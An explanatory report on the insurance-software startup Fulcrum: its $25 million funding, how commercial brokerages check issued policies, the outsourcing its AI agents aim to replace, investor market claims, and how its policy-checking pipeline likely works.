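# Fulcrum's $25 million funding and its AI agents for insurance brokerages

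## What insurance brokerages do after a policy is sold

Fulcrum is a San Francisco company that sells software to commercial insurance brokerages, the firms that arrange insurance for businesses and look after the policies afterwards. On 27 January 2026 it announced $25 million in combined seed and Series A funding, led by the venture capital firm CRV. A seed round is the first sizeable sum a young company raises by selling shares to outside investors, usually to build its product. A Series A normally follows once the company has some customers and wants money to win more. Fulcrum calls its products AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, a program trained to read and write text, to carry out tasks of several steps with documents and other programs. Fulcrum's agents do office work that brokerage staff and outside firms have long done by hand, much of it after the client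 has agreed to buy.

### From submission to renewal

A commercial policy involves a client, a carrier and usually a broker. The client is the business that needs coverage, and the carrier is the insurance company that issues the policy and pays claims. The broker works on behalf of the client but takes a commission from the carrier, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. American trade writers often call a brokerage an agency. A producer at the firm sells the insurance, and an account manager services the client's policies between purchase and renewal.

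The process starts with a submission, the documents a carrier uses to decide whether to offer coverage and at what price. Koch and Belka's *Creating high-quality commercial submissions for underwriters* says a submission should include application forms from ACORD (the industry's standards body), a written account of the business and its safety practices, a target premium, the date by which the broker needs an answer, and five or more years of loss runs, which are carriers' reports of a client's past claims. The Florida Statutes' section *Loss run statements for all lines of insurance* (2025) requires a carrier to supply a loss run within 15 days of a written request and to include the number of claims, the date of each loss and the amounts paid.

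Carriers that want the business reply with quotes. Agencies that answered the survey behind Ivans' *2025 Insurance Agency-Carrier Connectivity Trends* sent submissions to four or five carriers on average, and carriers declined 20 to 35 per cent of them. The brokerage turns the quotes into a proposal that sets out the coverage and price for the client. Once the client chooses, the brokerage instructs the carrier to bind the coverage, meaning to put it in force. To reduce the risk of errors and omissions (E&O), the outsourcing firm ReSource Pro recommends that this instruction refer to the latest quote and spell out any changes (*How Agencies Can Reduce E&O Risk Across the Policy Lifecycle*). That leaves a record of what the brokerage ordered.

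Coverage often begins before the carrier issues a policy, and a temporary document called a binder proves coverage in the meantime. *SR Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center* (Martin, 2002), a federal court opinion, treated a binder as a contract of insurance, not a promise to keep negotiating. The case also shows how long the wait for a policy can last. Willis, the broker for the leaseholders of the World Trade Center, sent the carrier Hartford a submission with Willis's own policy wording on 7 June 2001. Hartford quoted on 28 June, and Willis bound $32 million of coverage with it on 17 July. By 11 September, more than twenty carriers had signed binders, but hardly any had issued a policy. The parties then fought over which wording the binders carried, because Willis's definition of "occurrence" would limit Hartford to a single payment. Martin ruled that Hartford's binder included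 Willis's wording, the only one Hartford had received.

New York's insurance regulator, which had helped to settle disputes over the attack, pressed the industry to close the gap. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the regulator had given carriers a year to adopt procedures for delivering most large commercial policies within 30 days of the start of coverage. Later draft guidance, summarised by the legal blog InsureReinsure, defined the limit as 30 business days, with 18 for the carrier to get the terms to the broker and 12 for the broker to check them and deliver the policy to the client.

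Brokerage staff do other work during the wait. *Commercial Lines Marketing Specialist*, a job advertisement from the brokerage Higginbotham, makes the person who approached the carriers responsible for ordering the policies, updating the client's record, producing binders where necessary and issuing certificates. An account manager then takes over the account and any unfinished work, including policies that have not yet arrived or been checked.

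A certificate of insurance is a short document that shows a third party what coverage a client has. Landlords, lenders and owners of leased equipment ask for them, and ACORD's *Certificates of Insurance Frequently Asked Questions* puts the number at millions a year, most of them at renewal. A certificate cannot change the policy's terms. That requires an amendment, usually a document called an endorsement. States enforce this limit. Georgia, for example, forbids certificate wording that purports to expand coverage, and each violation of its certificate rules can bring a civil penalty of up to $5,000, according to the Georgia Office of the Commissioner of Insurance and Safety Fire's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Certificates of Insurance in Georgia* (2024).

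Most commercial policies last a year. Before one expires, the brokerage gathers new information and new loss runs, and the sequence begins again.

### Why an issued policy can differ from the quote

A discrepancy is a difference between the issued policy and the document it is checked against. Many discrepancies are slips. EZLynx's *New Business Policy Issued/Received*, a set of instructions for users of one brokerage database, mentions typing errors and missed checkboxes. Utica National's *E&O TIP*, advice from an insurer to agencies, adds missing locations, missing vehicles and wrong names for the insured. Some agencies estimate that at least 95 per cent of the policies they receive are accurate, but Utica National points out that 95 per cent still means a mistake in one policy out of 20.

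In other cases the carrier issued the policy it intended to. This happens particularly in surplus lines, the market for risks that ordinary carriers decline, where carriers are exempt from many state rules on policy terms. A column in Insurance Journal (2022) explains that a surplus lines carrier may never have intended to offer the coverage that the brokerage requested, so the policy can fail to meet the client's specification without containing an error. The columnist had also seen many forms that kept the same name and number while their coverage shrank, and only a new edition date showed the change.

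Carriers in the regulated market must generally tell clients when they reduce coverage at renewal, but the same column notes that many states make exceptions for particular kinds of insurance. It describes one carrier that cut its coverage for accidents with uninsured and underinsured drivers by about 90 per cent without notice.

Sometimes the brokerage introduces the difference itself. Insurance Journal's *E&O Insights* (2014) describes an agency whose quote for a client's property contained a protective safeguards endorsement, a clause that makes coverage depend on the client maintaining protections such as alarms or sprinklers. The agent left the endorsement out of the proposal. After a fire, the carrier denied the claim because the client had not maintained the safeguards. Comparing the policy with the proposal, which the client had read, would have exposed the problem, but comparing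 it with the quote would not have, since both contained the clause.

### How an account manager checks a policy

Policy checking means comparing an issued policy with the carrier's quote, the brokerage's order or the previous policy to find differences. Belka, in *Mastering the Fine Art of Policy Contract Checking*, recommends that account managers use the whole file: previous policies, proposals, premium comparisons, applications and correspondence with the carrier.

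Her checklist begins with items anyone could compare, such as the policy number, mailing address and dates, and moves on to items that require some knowledge of insurance. On a policy that covers claims made during its term, the checker confirms that the carrier has not moved the retroactive date forward, which would drop coverage for earlier events. On an umbrella policy, which adds liability coverage on top of other policies, the checker confirms that the schedule lists each of those policies with the right limits and dates. Endorsements need the most patience. The 2022 Insurance Journal column says endorsements cannot be checked accurately unless the list of forms gives each one's name, number and edition date. Belka warns that even this can fail with endorsements written for one surplus lines policy. The wording sometimes changes while the edition date stays the same, so someone has to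 read both versions.

EZLynx describes the clerical steps for checking a policy. An agency employee finds the policy in the database, checks the premium, and compares the coverages, limits, deductibles, locations, vehicles, drivers and endorsements with the request to bind. The employee then files a copy, completes a checklist and shares the policy with the client. If something is wrong, the agency alerts the carrier immediately. Carriers normally correct the existing policy by endorsement and rarely cancel it and start again. The employee records the request and sets a reminder to look for the correction after 10 days if the carrier sends its data electronically, or after 30 days if staff enter the policy by hand.

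Sources differ on what the agency should tell the client in the meantime. EZLynx instructs the agency to say that it is making changes and that an endorsement will follow. For surplus lines, the 2022 column advises against promising this once coverage has begun, because the agency has no authority to correct the policy and the carrier may refuse. It is safer to say that the policy falls short of what the client asked for and that the agency will try to improve it. The agency also should not hold back a faulty policy until the corrected one arrives. Insurance Journal's *Burand Agency E&O Blog* (2012) warns that a claim may come first, and that the carrier may then decide not to make the correction.

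An errors-and-omissions claim is a claim that a brokerage's professional mistake cost a client money. Clients who do not receive the coverage they expected "look to the agent for relief", according to Utica National's *6 Common Causes of Agents' E&O Claims*.

Despite those stakes, policy checking is the first thing overworked account managers drop, according to Belka, a consultant who also audits agencies for an insurer. In *Policy Checking*, written for ReSource Pro, Grow finds that many agencies assign the task to junior staff as training and that backlogs are frequent. Neither writer gives figures, and Grow's employer sells a solution to the problem, but the two work in different parts of the industry and both describe the task being neglected.

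### The agency management system

Brokerages keep their client records, policies and documents in a database called an agency management system. The one Fulcrum names is Applied Epic. Its maker, Applied Systems, says in *Applied Epic* that 81 per cent of the 100 largest US brokers use its technology, a figure that covers all its products. Producers, account managers and finance staff are meant to work from the same record, so a wrong coverage limit there can end up in a certificate, an invoice or next year's application.

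Brokerage staff still type much of the information into that record. The client describes the business by phone or email, and someone types the answers into application forms. The carrier sends its quote as a document, and someone copies the terms into a proposal. Once the policy is finished, the carrier can send its data straight into the brokerage's system, which the trade calls download. But Piro (2021), a consultant who advises agencies, reports in *Commercial Insurance Download Policies* that many account managers do not want download for commercial clients. Piro suggests that agencies try it first on their smallest books of business (portfolios of clients), and expects about a fifth of the work to need human attention even then.

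Ivans, an Applied Systems company that runs such connections, says manual work persists in commercial insurance because of habit and systems that do not communicate with one another. In its 2025 survey of more than 700 volunteers from agencies, carriers and technology companies, 72 per cent wanted carriers to automate more of the submission process, according to Reinsurance News (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025). The figure is only a rough guide to the trade as a whole, because people who volunteer for a survey about connectivity probably care about it more than most, and Ivans sells connections meant to reduce manual work. In an article it sponsored in April 2026, Fulcrum similarly describes an account manager who spends half the morning downloading attachments, renaming files and asking for missing details, with submissions in spreadsheets and servicing in the management system.

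### Sending the work to outsourcing firms

Brokerages turned to cheaper labor before they found better software. They hired outsourcing firms, known in the trade as BPOs (for business process outsourcing), which are often offshore and do routine brokerage work for a fee. ReSource Pro, one of the early BPOs, began with an emergency. According to Insurance Journal's *Agencies Outsourcing to China to Reduce Backlogs, Free Up Resources* (2010), a New York firm called The Distinguished Programs Group had to rewrite 13,000 policies in ten weeks in 2003 after one of its carriers collapsed. It turned to a former employee who had gone to teach English in China. He hired local graduates, who worked on the New York firm's files remotely. Between 2005 and 2008, ReSource Pro grew from five clients to 60 and from 42 employees to 469.

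Cost was an obvious attraction of outsourcing. ReSource Pro calculated in 2010 that an office worker with a $30,000 salary cost an American agency about $75,000 a year, including taxes, training, space and equipment, and that outsourcing halved that cost. Because of the time difference, an agency could also leave paperwork in the evening and find it finished in the morning. One customer, Sheila Kenyon of J. Rolfe Davis Insurance in Florida, liked that the staff in China had no telephone calls to interrupt them and that her own staff could concentrate on clients.

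Outsourcing firms now put less weight on wages. Armstrong, chief revenue officer of ReSource Pro, makes the company's case in *Insurance Outsourcing Solutions for All*. He argues that brokerages buy capacity because they struggle to recruit, as the workforce is ageing and young people find repetitive processing dull. ReSource Pro has grown to more than 4,000 employees in China, India and the United States. Outsource2india, another outsourcing firm, says it assigned and trained staff to handle one customer's policy checking and certificates and had them working within seven business days.

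The drawback is that work has to be passed back and forth. TIC's *Broker of Record New Business Process* (2024), an agency's chart of what happens when a client appoints it to take over existing insurance, shows the pattern. A market specialist has ReSource Pro type the application forms for the agency's established producers, then sends the forms to the carrier. Later the specialist has ReSource Pro prepare the proposal and gives it to the producer, who goes through the policy with the client. A separate employee handles service requests and certificates throughout. The chart gives no times for ReSource Pro's steps, so it doesn't show how many days the handoffs take.

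In its funding announcement, Fulcrum says its software cut policy delivery from at least 15 days to the same day. It blames delays and errors on repeated handoffs between outsourcing firms, account managers and carriers. Fulcrum has an obvious interest in making the older method look slow, and it does not explain there how it measured the 15 days. The figure is at least plausible, since New York's draft guidance allowed brokers 12 business days, or a little over two calendar weeks. It is also consistent with the outsourcing firms' promise of overnight work, because a checker can finish a comparison by morning and the policy can still wait a week for an account manager or carrier to answer a question about it.

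The more serious weakness is that the outside checker may not have the records needed to check the policy. According to the 2022 Insurance Journal column, renewals are manageable because a brokerage with reasonable records can supply last year's policy. New business is harder because the checker needs every document from the negotiation with the surplus lines broker, and some of what the producer agreed to may be only in the producer's notes or not written down at all. The columnist sees the same problem when a producer hands the work to an account manager in the same office.

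## What the company and its investors say about the funding

Arjun Mangla, Fulcrum's chief executive, gave Axios the exclusive on the funding. In its own announcement, Fulcrum listed three venture capital firms (CRV, South Park Commons and Foundation Capital) and a group of unnamed individual investors from insurance and technology.

Fulcrum has described its plans for the money only in general terms, without giving a budget, hiring target or date for a new product. *Fulcrum lands $25 million as AI-driven insurtechs dominate venture capital race* (Araullo, 2026) reports that the company intends to extend its software and win more large commercial and specialty brokerages as customers. In a blog post that week, Fulcrum wrote that the funding would let it go deeper into the systems that insurance runs on.

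### The seed round and the Series A

Fulcrum raised part of the $25 million more than two years before announcing it. South Park Commons and Foundation Capital led the seed round in late 2023, according to Tonelli and Planeta in *Fulcrum Unveils Policy Checking AI to Transform Insurance Workflows*, a company post from September 2025. Foundation Capital writes in *Building the context graph for insurance*, its post about the investment, that it led the seed round and CRV led the Series A. Fulcrum's announcement describes the combined sum as funding led by CRV, although CRV led only the Series A.

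Fulcrum has not published the size of either round. Coverager's *Fulcrum Inc*, an entry in a trade database, lists four funding rounds totaling $25 million but does not publicly show the amount of each. Fulcrum therefore raised less than $25 million in new money in January.

The brokerages M3 and Holmes Murphy provided some of the seed money through BrokerTech Ventures, which connects brokerages with young technology companies. Foundation Capital's post names M3, Heffernan and Hylant as customers but does not mention M3's investment. A brokerage with a stake in its supplier may examine the product more closely than other buyers, and Tonelli and Planeta say that leading brokerages helped refine Fulcrum's product. But such a brokerage also gains when others buy the software, so M3's purchase is weaker evidence of demand than one by a firm that has not invested.

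### The founders and the company

Mangla founded Fulcrum in 2023 with Sambhav Anand, its chief technology officer. Mangla has two computer science degrees from Columbia and worked at Uber and the consulting firm McKinsey, while Anand came from the consumer lender Affirm, according to *Fulcrum*, a profile of the company by its investor South Park Commons. Mangla's entry seems to predate Fulcrum, since it describes him as still at McKinsey and looking into what happens to customers after they buy hardware. This suggests that insurance was not his first idea. Foundation Capital presents the founders as having studied brokerages' problems firsthand. Both accounts can be true if Mangla changed direction before starting the company.

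Fulcrum had no customers when Foundation Capital first met the founders. The investor then introduced them to prospective buyers, including one that became one of Fulcrum's largest customers, and helped them find advisers and a first head of sales. Foundation Capital also says the founders took half-built software to their first industry conference and brokers signed contracts within days. This is some evidence of demand beyond the investor's own contacts, though the account comes from the investor. Foundation Capital says revenue grew fivefold in six months but gives no starting figure, so Fulcrum could have had a substantial business or only a handful of early contracts.

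Coverager's *Fulcrum acquires Megaphone* puts Fulcrum at around 40 employees after growth of about 150 per cent in a year, which implies about 16 a year earlier. Megaphone, the company it bought, ran a marketing platform for cryptocurrency projects that had more than five million users. Megaphone's co-founders, Albert Hu and Catherine Chang, joined Fulcrum as founding product manager and founding product designer. Fulcrum's post about the purchase discusses the two founders and the need for better design but mentions no plans for Megaphone's software, so the deal looks like a way of hiring them.

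Fulcrum's purchase of Megaphone became public between late January and 19 May 2026. Fulcrum's post about it is undated but was online by 19 May, and Coverager's article mentions the Series A of late January. No later funding round or acquisition by Fulcrum appears to have become public by early December 2026.

### How many large brokerages use Fulcrum

In September 2025, Tonelli and Planeta wrote that 10 of the top 50 brokers relied on Fulcrum. In its announcement four months later, the company said only that "many" of the top 50 US brokerages were customers. Foundation Capital put the share at nearly a third, or about 16 firms. Araullo, citing the company, reported nearly half, or about 24.

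The two January fractions cannot both be right if they use the same date and the same definition of a customer. None of the sources says which ranking the "top 50" comes from or what counts as using Fulcrum. A large brokerage can buy software for one office, or try it with one team, before the whole firm adopts it, and a count that includes trials will be higher than a count of full contracts. Foundation Capital may also have used an older list.

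Growth from 10 firms to 16 in four months seems believable for a company that was hiring quickly. Growth to 24 would mean 14 new large customers in that time, which is possible but harder to believe without their names. Only the September figure is exact, and it also comes from the company.

### Foundation Capital's market argument

Foundation Capital argues that AI agents can compete for the $4.6 trillion that enterprises spend each year on salaries and outsourced services. Sellers of business software normally compete for their customers' software budgets, which Foundation Capital puts at $200 billion. An agent that checks a policy does work that a brokerage would otherwise pay an employee or an outsourcing firm to do, so its maker can charge for that work. Foundation Capital calls this "services-as-software". It considers brokerages a good target because they are a $260 billion market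 in the United States and still do most of their work by hand.

None of these figures measures spending that Fulcrum could win. The $4.6 trillion covers far more than insurance. The $260 billion covers the whole brokerage trade, whose income also goes to sales staff, rent and profits. In Fulcrum's announcement, Reid Christian of CRV places brokers at the center of a "trillion-dollar market", which presumably counts clients' insurance premiums, most of which go to carriers.

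In *Insurance Distribution*, a report on listed brokers, Klauber, Hirsch and Bass (2026) of the investment bank William Blair estimate that large brokers spend 25 to 35 per cent of revenue on the middle office, the staff who support sales and service clients. They estimate that AI could make this work 10 to 15 per cent more efficient. Foundation Capital puts the revenue of the 100 largest brokers at $80.5 billion. If the analysts' percentages hold for all 100, the middle office costs between $20 billion and $28 billion a year, and the gain from AI would be worth roughly $2 billion to $4 billion.

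The analysts allowed for the cost of using AI, so that sum is closer to what brokers would keep than to what vendors could charge. It also covers much more than the tasks Fulcrum's agents do, and brokers would split their spending among several vendors and their own software. Still, even a small share of a market that size could support a company that has raised $25 million, so the case for the investment does not depend on the trillion-dollar figures.

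The claim about salaries is weaker. Klauber and colleagues expect AI to slow hiring in the middle office but not to reduce existing staff much, partly because brokerages train people there for client-facing jobs. If they are right, much of the money now spent on salaries would still go to salaries. Outsourcing fees are easier to redirect, since a brokerage can end a contract without dismissing its own employees. Fulcrum presents its software as a replacement for outsourcing firms.

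Some of the largest brokers, however, do this work in their own service centers. Gallagher has 18,300 people in such centers, about a quarter of its workforce, up from 2,700 in 2016. To win spending from these brokers, Fulcrum would have to persuade them to change operations they have spent years building.

The analysts largely agree with Fulcrum's investors about the technology. Earlier automation worked when information arrived in a fixed format, but brokers receive emails and documents in whatever format their clients and carriers choose. Language models handle that variety much better. William Blair does business with companies it covers, and the analysts' case for broker shares rests partly on savings from AI, so they have a stake in this view, like the investors. Their summary lists FurtherAI, a rival vendor, among the companies to watch but omits Fulcrum.

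### The "context graph"

Foundation Capital also believes Fulcrum is building something more durable than automation. The software is supposed to record what happened and why each time it handles a task. As these records accumulate and connect, they form what the investor calls a context graph, a searchable account of how a brokerage makes its decisions. Knowledge that employees now keep in chat threads or in their heads would become available to everyone at the brokerage. Foundation Capital does not explain how this would protect Fulcrum from competitors, but it probably reasons that a later rival could match the software and still lack the accumulated records.

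Suppose a policy arrives with a higher deductible than the carrier quoted, and the account manager accepts it. The software could store both documents, the difference between them, and the approver's name. The reason for the approval is harder to capture. If the producer agreed to the deductible by email, Fulcrum might be able to find the message through its connection to the brokerage's email. If the producer agreed by phone, someone would have to type in an explanation, and busy account managers tend to skip that kind of task.

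Foundation Capital does not explain how the software would learn reasons that nobody wrote down. Those reasons would be the most valuable part of the record, because a rival could also read the emails and policies once a brokerage gave it access. Only the corrections, approvals and explanations that employees enter while using Fulcrum would be new.

Neither the investor's post nor Fulcrum's announcement states who owns the records or whether Fulcrum may use one customer's records to improve its service to another. If each brokerage controls its own records, Fulcrum could not simply combine them into one history for the industry. Large brokerages compete with one another, and their reasons for accepting or refusing a carrier's terms are commercially sensitive. Klauber and colleagues expect the larger, integrated brokers to benefit most from AI, partly because of their proprietary data. A broker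 that shares this view has good reason not to let a supplier pool its records with those of other brokers.

Separate histories could still help Fulcrum. A new account manager could look up why a predecessor accepted an exclusion, and a brokerage might hesitate to change vendors if it could not take that history along. This advantage is common in business software, which is often troublesome to replace, and falls well short of Foundation Capital's hope that Fulcrum will become the "operational backbone of the entire industry". A large brokerage could also weaken the advantage by insisting on a contract that lets it export everything.

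### Rival vendors and money for insurance AI

Before Fulcrum announced its $25 million, FurtherAI raised the same sum in an October 2025 Series A led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to PYMNTS's *FurtherAI Raises $25 Million for AI Workspace for Insurance*. Including a $5 million seed round six months earlier, it had raised $30 million in total, compared with Fulcrum's $25 million. FurtherAI sells to carriers as well as brokers, and its software handles submissions, policy comparison and claims. Outmarket, like Fulcrum, makes AI software for insurance brokers. It raised a $17 million Series A in May 2026, Axios reported. Other investors are backing a company called AGI, which raised $70 million in July to buy insurance firms and run them with AI, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AGI raises $70M to buy up and transform insurance firms*.

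Fulcrum's Series A was smaller than the 2026 average for insurance technology companies. That average was nearly $27 million, up from $13.5 million in 2025, according to *Quarterly InsurTech Insights and Annual Almanac* (2026) from the investment bank FT Partners. Fulcrum's $25 million total includes its seed money, so its Series A was below $25 million. A few very large rounds can raise the average, so the comparison does not show that investors thought less of Fulcrum than of a typical company.

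Investors had already been moving towards suppliers like these. In 2025, 58 per cent of deals in property and casualty insurance technology went to companies that sell to other businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Insurtech Funding Surges on Record Re/Insurance Investments* (2026). Across the sector, the share going to brokers and similar sellers of insurance fell to 35 per cent, the lowest on record. Both figures come from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re.

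AI's share of insurtech funding was 74.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Araullo. It rose to 77.9 per cent in the next quarter and 95.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, when Fulcrum announced its round, according to Insurance Business' *AI start-ups capture record 95.2% of insurtech funding*. In the second quarter it reached 99.1 per cent, or $2.42 billion of $2.44 billion, according to Gallagher Re's *Global InsurTech Report Q2 2026* (2026).

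These percentages depend heavily on definitions. FT Partners counts "AI-native" companies, a narrower label than Gallagher Re's "AI-focused", and finds that they accounted for 47 per cent of financings in the first half of 2026. The two firms also disagree on the direction of the market. Gallagher Re reported the best quarter for funding in four years, while FT Partners put funding in the same quarter at about $1.5 billion, down 59 per cent from a year earlier.

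ICEYE, which makes images of the Earth from space, accounts for more than half of the difference between Gallagher Re's and FT Partners' totals. Its $520 million round made up about a fifth of Gallagher Re's figure, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Dominates Insurtech Funding in Q2 As Early-Stage Deals Cool Sharply*. FT Partners does not include ICEYE in its list of the quarter's rounds above $100 million. Funding totals for a category that includes both ICEYE and a policy-checking company give little idea of how much money is available for brokerage software.

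Gallagher Re also found that early-stage funding fell by more than half, from $548 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $264 million in the second, even as total funding rose. Wells (2026) reports in *InsurTech funding hits four-year high as AI firms capture 99% of investment* that Andrew Johnston, the firm's head of insurance technology, found it paradoxical that individual companies were raising and spending more cash than ever when AI was supposed to make things cheaper.

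By October, executives at the software vendors Sapiens and Sixfold expected a funding squeeze and failures among AI vendors, according to Insurance Business' *Insurtech AI shakeout looms as start-ups crowd the market* (2026). Both companies would benefit from fewer competitors, but the fall in early-stage funding makes their forecast plausible. Fulcrum has not published its costs or cash balance, so outsiders cannot tell how long it could operate without raising more money.

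## How Fulcrum's agents check a policy and do other brokerage work

Fulcrum sells brokerages two kinds of software. One is an assistant that produces a document on request, such as a summary of a client's insurance. The other carries out a whole procedure: policy checking, proposals or certificates. Lexie Tonelli, Fulcrum's head of strategy and operations, described both in *Reclaiming broker time*, an article produced in partnership with the company. Fulcrum starts rolling out the assistants within five days. A chosen group of employees normally tests the procedure software for two to four weeks before the whole team gets it.

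Fulcrum has described what goes into a policy check and what staff do with the result, but it has disclosed much less about the steps in between. The best guide to those steps is how other companies build such systems.

### From the inbox to a list of discrepancies

The software first needs the documents. At Higginbotham, Fulcrum connects to the brokerage's email and agency management system, takes in policies, binders and proposals, and compares them with the records on file, according to Fulcrum's report on that customer. At Heffernan Insurance Brokers, account manager Lauren Sebastiani uploads the new policy and last year's policy herself, according to an Insurance Journal article that Fulcrum sponsored. Fulcrum's Outlook add-in can read only the message that the user has open, according to its listing in Microsoft's marketplace, so monitoring an inbox continuously would require another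 connection.

Some older systems have no convenient way for other software to connect. Fulcrum's job advertisement *Senior Software Engineer* (October 2025) mentions "deep browser automations into legacy systems". In browser automation, a program clicks and types on a web page much as an employee would. It can fail when someone redesigns the page.

The documents compared in a check limit what it can find. Comparing this year's policy with last year's shows what changed at renewal, but not whether the carrier left out something the client requested for the first time this year. To catch that omission, the software needs the quote or the brokerage's order. Fulcrum's product page *Your policies, perfectly maintained* lists comparisons with client requirements, submissions and existing coverage.

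Next, the software has to turn each file into text. Some PDFs already contain text that a program can copy, while scanned pages need optical character recognition, which converts images of letters into text. Tables often cause errors because a dollar amount can end up beside the wrong heading. Fulcrum has not explained how it handles this step. Fulcrum's *Applied AI Platform Lead* (2025), another job advertisement, mentions PDFs of more than 100 megabytes and "multi-pass extraction", which means going through the same document several times. A first pass might find the list of forms, and a later one the details in each form.

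Extraction turns the text into labelled values, such as a policy number, an expiry date or a limit. Fulcrum's marketplace listing advertises more than 1,000 data points per check. Fulcrum's *How Sihle Insurance Group Cut Policy Delivery Time by 30+ Days*, a report on a Florida agency, describes hundreds of fields. The figures may refer to different versions of the software or different kinds of policy, and neither measures how often the extracted values are right.

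The software must then match each value or clause with its counterpart in the other document. A wrong match can make it report a discrepancy that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Fulcrum does not describe how its software does the matching. The Garage at Northwestern's *Founding Staff AI Engineer*, a job advertisement for a company that works with similar documents, asks for experience with "clause-level segmentation" and normalisation. Segmentation splits a document into separate clauses. Normalisation puts different ways of writing the same thing into one form, so that "$1M" and "1,000,000" count as equal. Matching is still difficult after these steps because carriers use different names for the same coverage and put it in different places.

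Once the values are matched, ordinary code can compare numbers and dates. Comparing wording is harder, and developers generally use a language model for it. Fulcrum has not disclosed how it divides the work between the two.

Fulcrum describes the result more clearly. Members of Higginbotham's checking team log in to find a line-by-line list of possible exceptions. Fulcrum promises on its product page that every step is "traceable to the source", and it mentions lineage tracking, or recording where each piece of data came from, in its job advertisement for the platform lead. A reviewer who doubts an item can then open the original page. This doesn't help reviewers catch an endorsement that the software overlooked, because it won't be on the list.

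### The language models and the stages around them

According to its funding announcement, Fulcrum combines several large language models with its own stages for retrieval, reasoning and validation. In the announcement, chief technology officer Sambhav Anand argues that earlier software, which relied on prewritten rules of thumb, could not handle the variety of documents at a large brokerage.

Retrieval means finding the passages relevant to a question before the model answers it. To determine whether a policy covers a building owner, the software might retrieve the definition of an insured and any endorsements that change it. Missing a passage can make the answer wrong. For example, if a clause on page 30 grants coverage and an endorsement on page 240 removes it, a model that receives only page 30 will report coverage that does not exist.

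In the reasoning stage, the model works through intermediate steps before answering. To check an exclusion, it might look up the defined terms, check the endorsements for exceptions and then compare the result with the quote. Fulcrum's advertisement also mentions tool-calling, in which the model has another program do part of the job, such as a calculation or a database search.

Validation checks the output. The simplest checks are fixed rules, such as that a policy should expire after it begins, or that a passage the model quotes should appear in the document. Fulcrum does not say which rules it uses. Its job advertisement mentions self-evaluation, where a model grades a model's work, and automated regression tests, which rerun old cases after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. The advertisement listed these as tasks for a new employee, so some of the tools may not have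 existed in September 2025.

The need for validation grows with the number of steps. Errors compound when agents pass work along a chain, according to a Fortune (2025) article about the start-up Fern Labs. If errors were independent, a system that got each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete five steps correctly only about 77 per cent of the time. One remedy is to give several agents the same task and act only where they agree. Asking an agent to check its own work is less dependable, because the same model may not check equally well every time.

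Fulcrum says it uses both closed and open-source models but does not name them. The announcement calls the models "purpose-built for the insurance lifecycle". That could mean Fulcrum fine-tunes models, which is further training on insurance examples, or gives general models detailed insurance instructions. A third job advertisement, *Applied AI Engineer*, lists fine-tuning as part of the engineer's work.

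Fulcrum promises on its homepage, *Build the brokerage of the future*, that it never uses customers' data to train models. However, its *Terms of Service* allow it to use aggregated, anonymised or de-identified data from customers' use of the software to develop its products. These are compatible if Fulcrum trains on documents from elsewhere and uses the de-identified data for other improvements. The terms also resolve part of the ownership question that Foundation Capital's "context graph" raises. Unless a signed contract provides otherwise, customers own their documents and the output the software generates for them, and Fulcrum owns the workflows, templates and models.

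Fulcrum has not published error rates for any of these stages. The measures that would matter most to a brokerage are recall, the share of real discrepancies that a check finds, and precision, the share of flagged discrepancies that are real. Systems of this kind often score each finding and send it to a person only if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false alarms people must review but can also hide real discrepancies from them. Fulcrum has not disclosed whether it uses a threshold.

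### A contractor's policy checked against its quote

Suppose a renovation contractor buys general liability insurance, which pays when the contractor's work injures someone or damages their property. The carrier emails a quote with the full text of one exclusion attached, then issues a policy that differs from those documents in four places.

| Item | Quote and attachment | Issued policy |
|---|---|---|
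| Limit for all claims in the year | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Additional-insured endorsements | One for work in progress and one for completed work | Only the one for work in progress |
| Residential exclusion | Excludes "construction of new residential buildings" | Excludes "work on residential buildings" |
| Mailing address | 410 Mill Street | 22 Dock Road |

The error in the limit is the easiest to catch. Both documents state the limit as a number, usually clearly labeled near the front, and the software can easily compare the two. The main danger is extracting the wrong number, since a liability policy has several limits. For example, the contractor's limit for a single accident might also be $1,000,000, and correctly so.

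An additional-insured endorsement extends the contractor's coverage to someone else, often the building's owner. Comparing the quote's list of forms with the policy's should reveal the missing endorsement if both lists are complete. But the endorsements for completed work and for work in progress may have nearly identical titles, so a loose match could pair the quote's completed-work endorsement with the policy's work-in-progress one, and the missing form would go unnoticed. The owner might discover the gap only when someone is hurt after the contractor has left.

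The exclusion is much harder to check. The new wording is shorter but takes away far more coverage because it also excludes renovation, which is the contractor's whole business if its customers are apartment owners. A program can highlight the changed words instantly if it has both texts. But many quotes list an exclusion only by title and form number, and the carrier may have changed the wording without changing either. In that case, without the attachment from the email, the software would find the same title and number in each document and treat them as a match.

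Even with both texts, someone has to work out whether the change matters. The policy may define "residential building" narrowly, or another endorsement may restore coverage for renovation. The answer also depends on what the contractor does, which might appear in the application or only in the producer's notes. Deans & Homer similarly say in *AI Quote Comparison Tools* that current tools for comparing proposals are good at finding visible differences but much less reliable on how the parts of a policy work together.

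Fulcrum's marketplace listing advertises detection of "subtle verbiage changes" in policies of more than 300 pages, but the company's September 2025 job advertisement gives "endorsement comparison" as an example of a new module still to be planned. The listing is undated, so Fulcrum may have added the feature after the job advertisement, or it may have had a basic version and wanted a better one. The software also needs to separate important changes from harmless ones. Carriers make many harmless edits, and a broker reading a list of every edit could easily miss the one that removes the contractor's coverage.

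Comparing addresses is easy, but it does not show which address is right. If the contractor moved to Mill Street and the brokerage never updated its record, a policy that still listed Dock Road would match that record. Sebastiani found an address change at Heffernan that an outsourced check had missed and that had then gone uncorrected for a whole policy year.

### What people review and approve

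Brokerage staff do a good deal of manual work alongside Fulcrum's software, by the company's own accounts of its customers, although Fulcrum said in its announcement that the software finds discrepancies and "updates client records without manual intervention". At Higginbotham, members of the checking team inspect the items, push updates into the agency management system and generate change requests to carriers. At Crest Insurance Group, account managers review the findings and decide what to do before updating the system, according to Fulcrum. Sihle's assistants fix the simple problems and leave the complex ones to account managers.

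The contrast is sharpest at Heffernan. Fulcrum says in its report on the brokerage that its agent can "fully automate policy checking from start to finish", but Sebastiani, who works there, describes uploading the policies, reviewing a checklist and pushing the updates to Applied Epic. Fulcrum published or sponsored all of these accounts and is unlikely to exaggerate how much work its customers still do, so they are good evidence that people remain involved.

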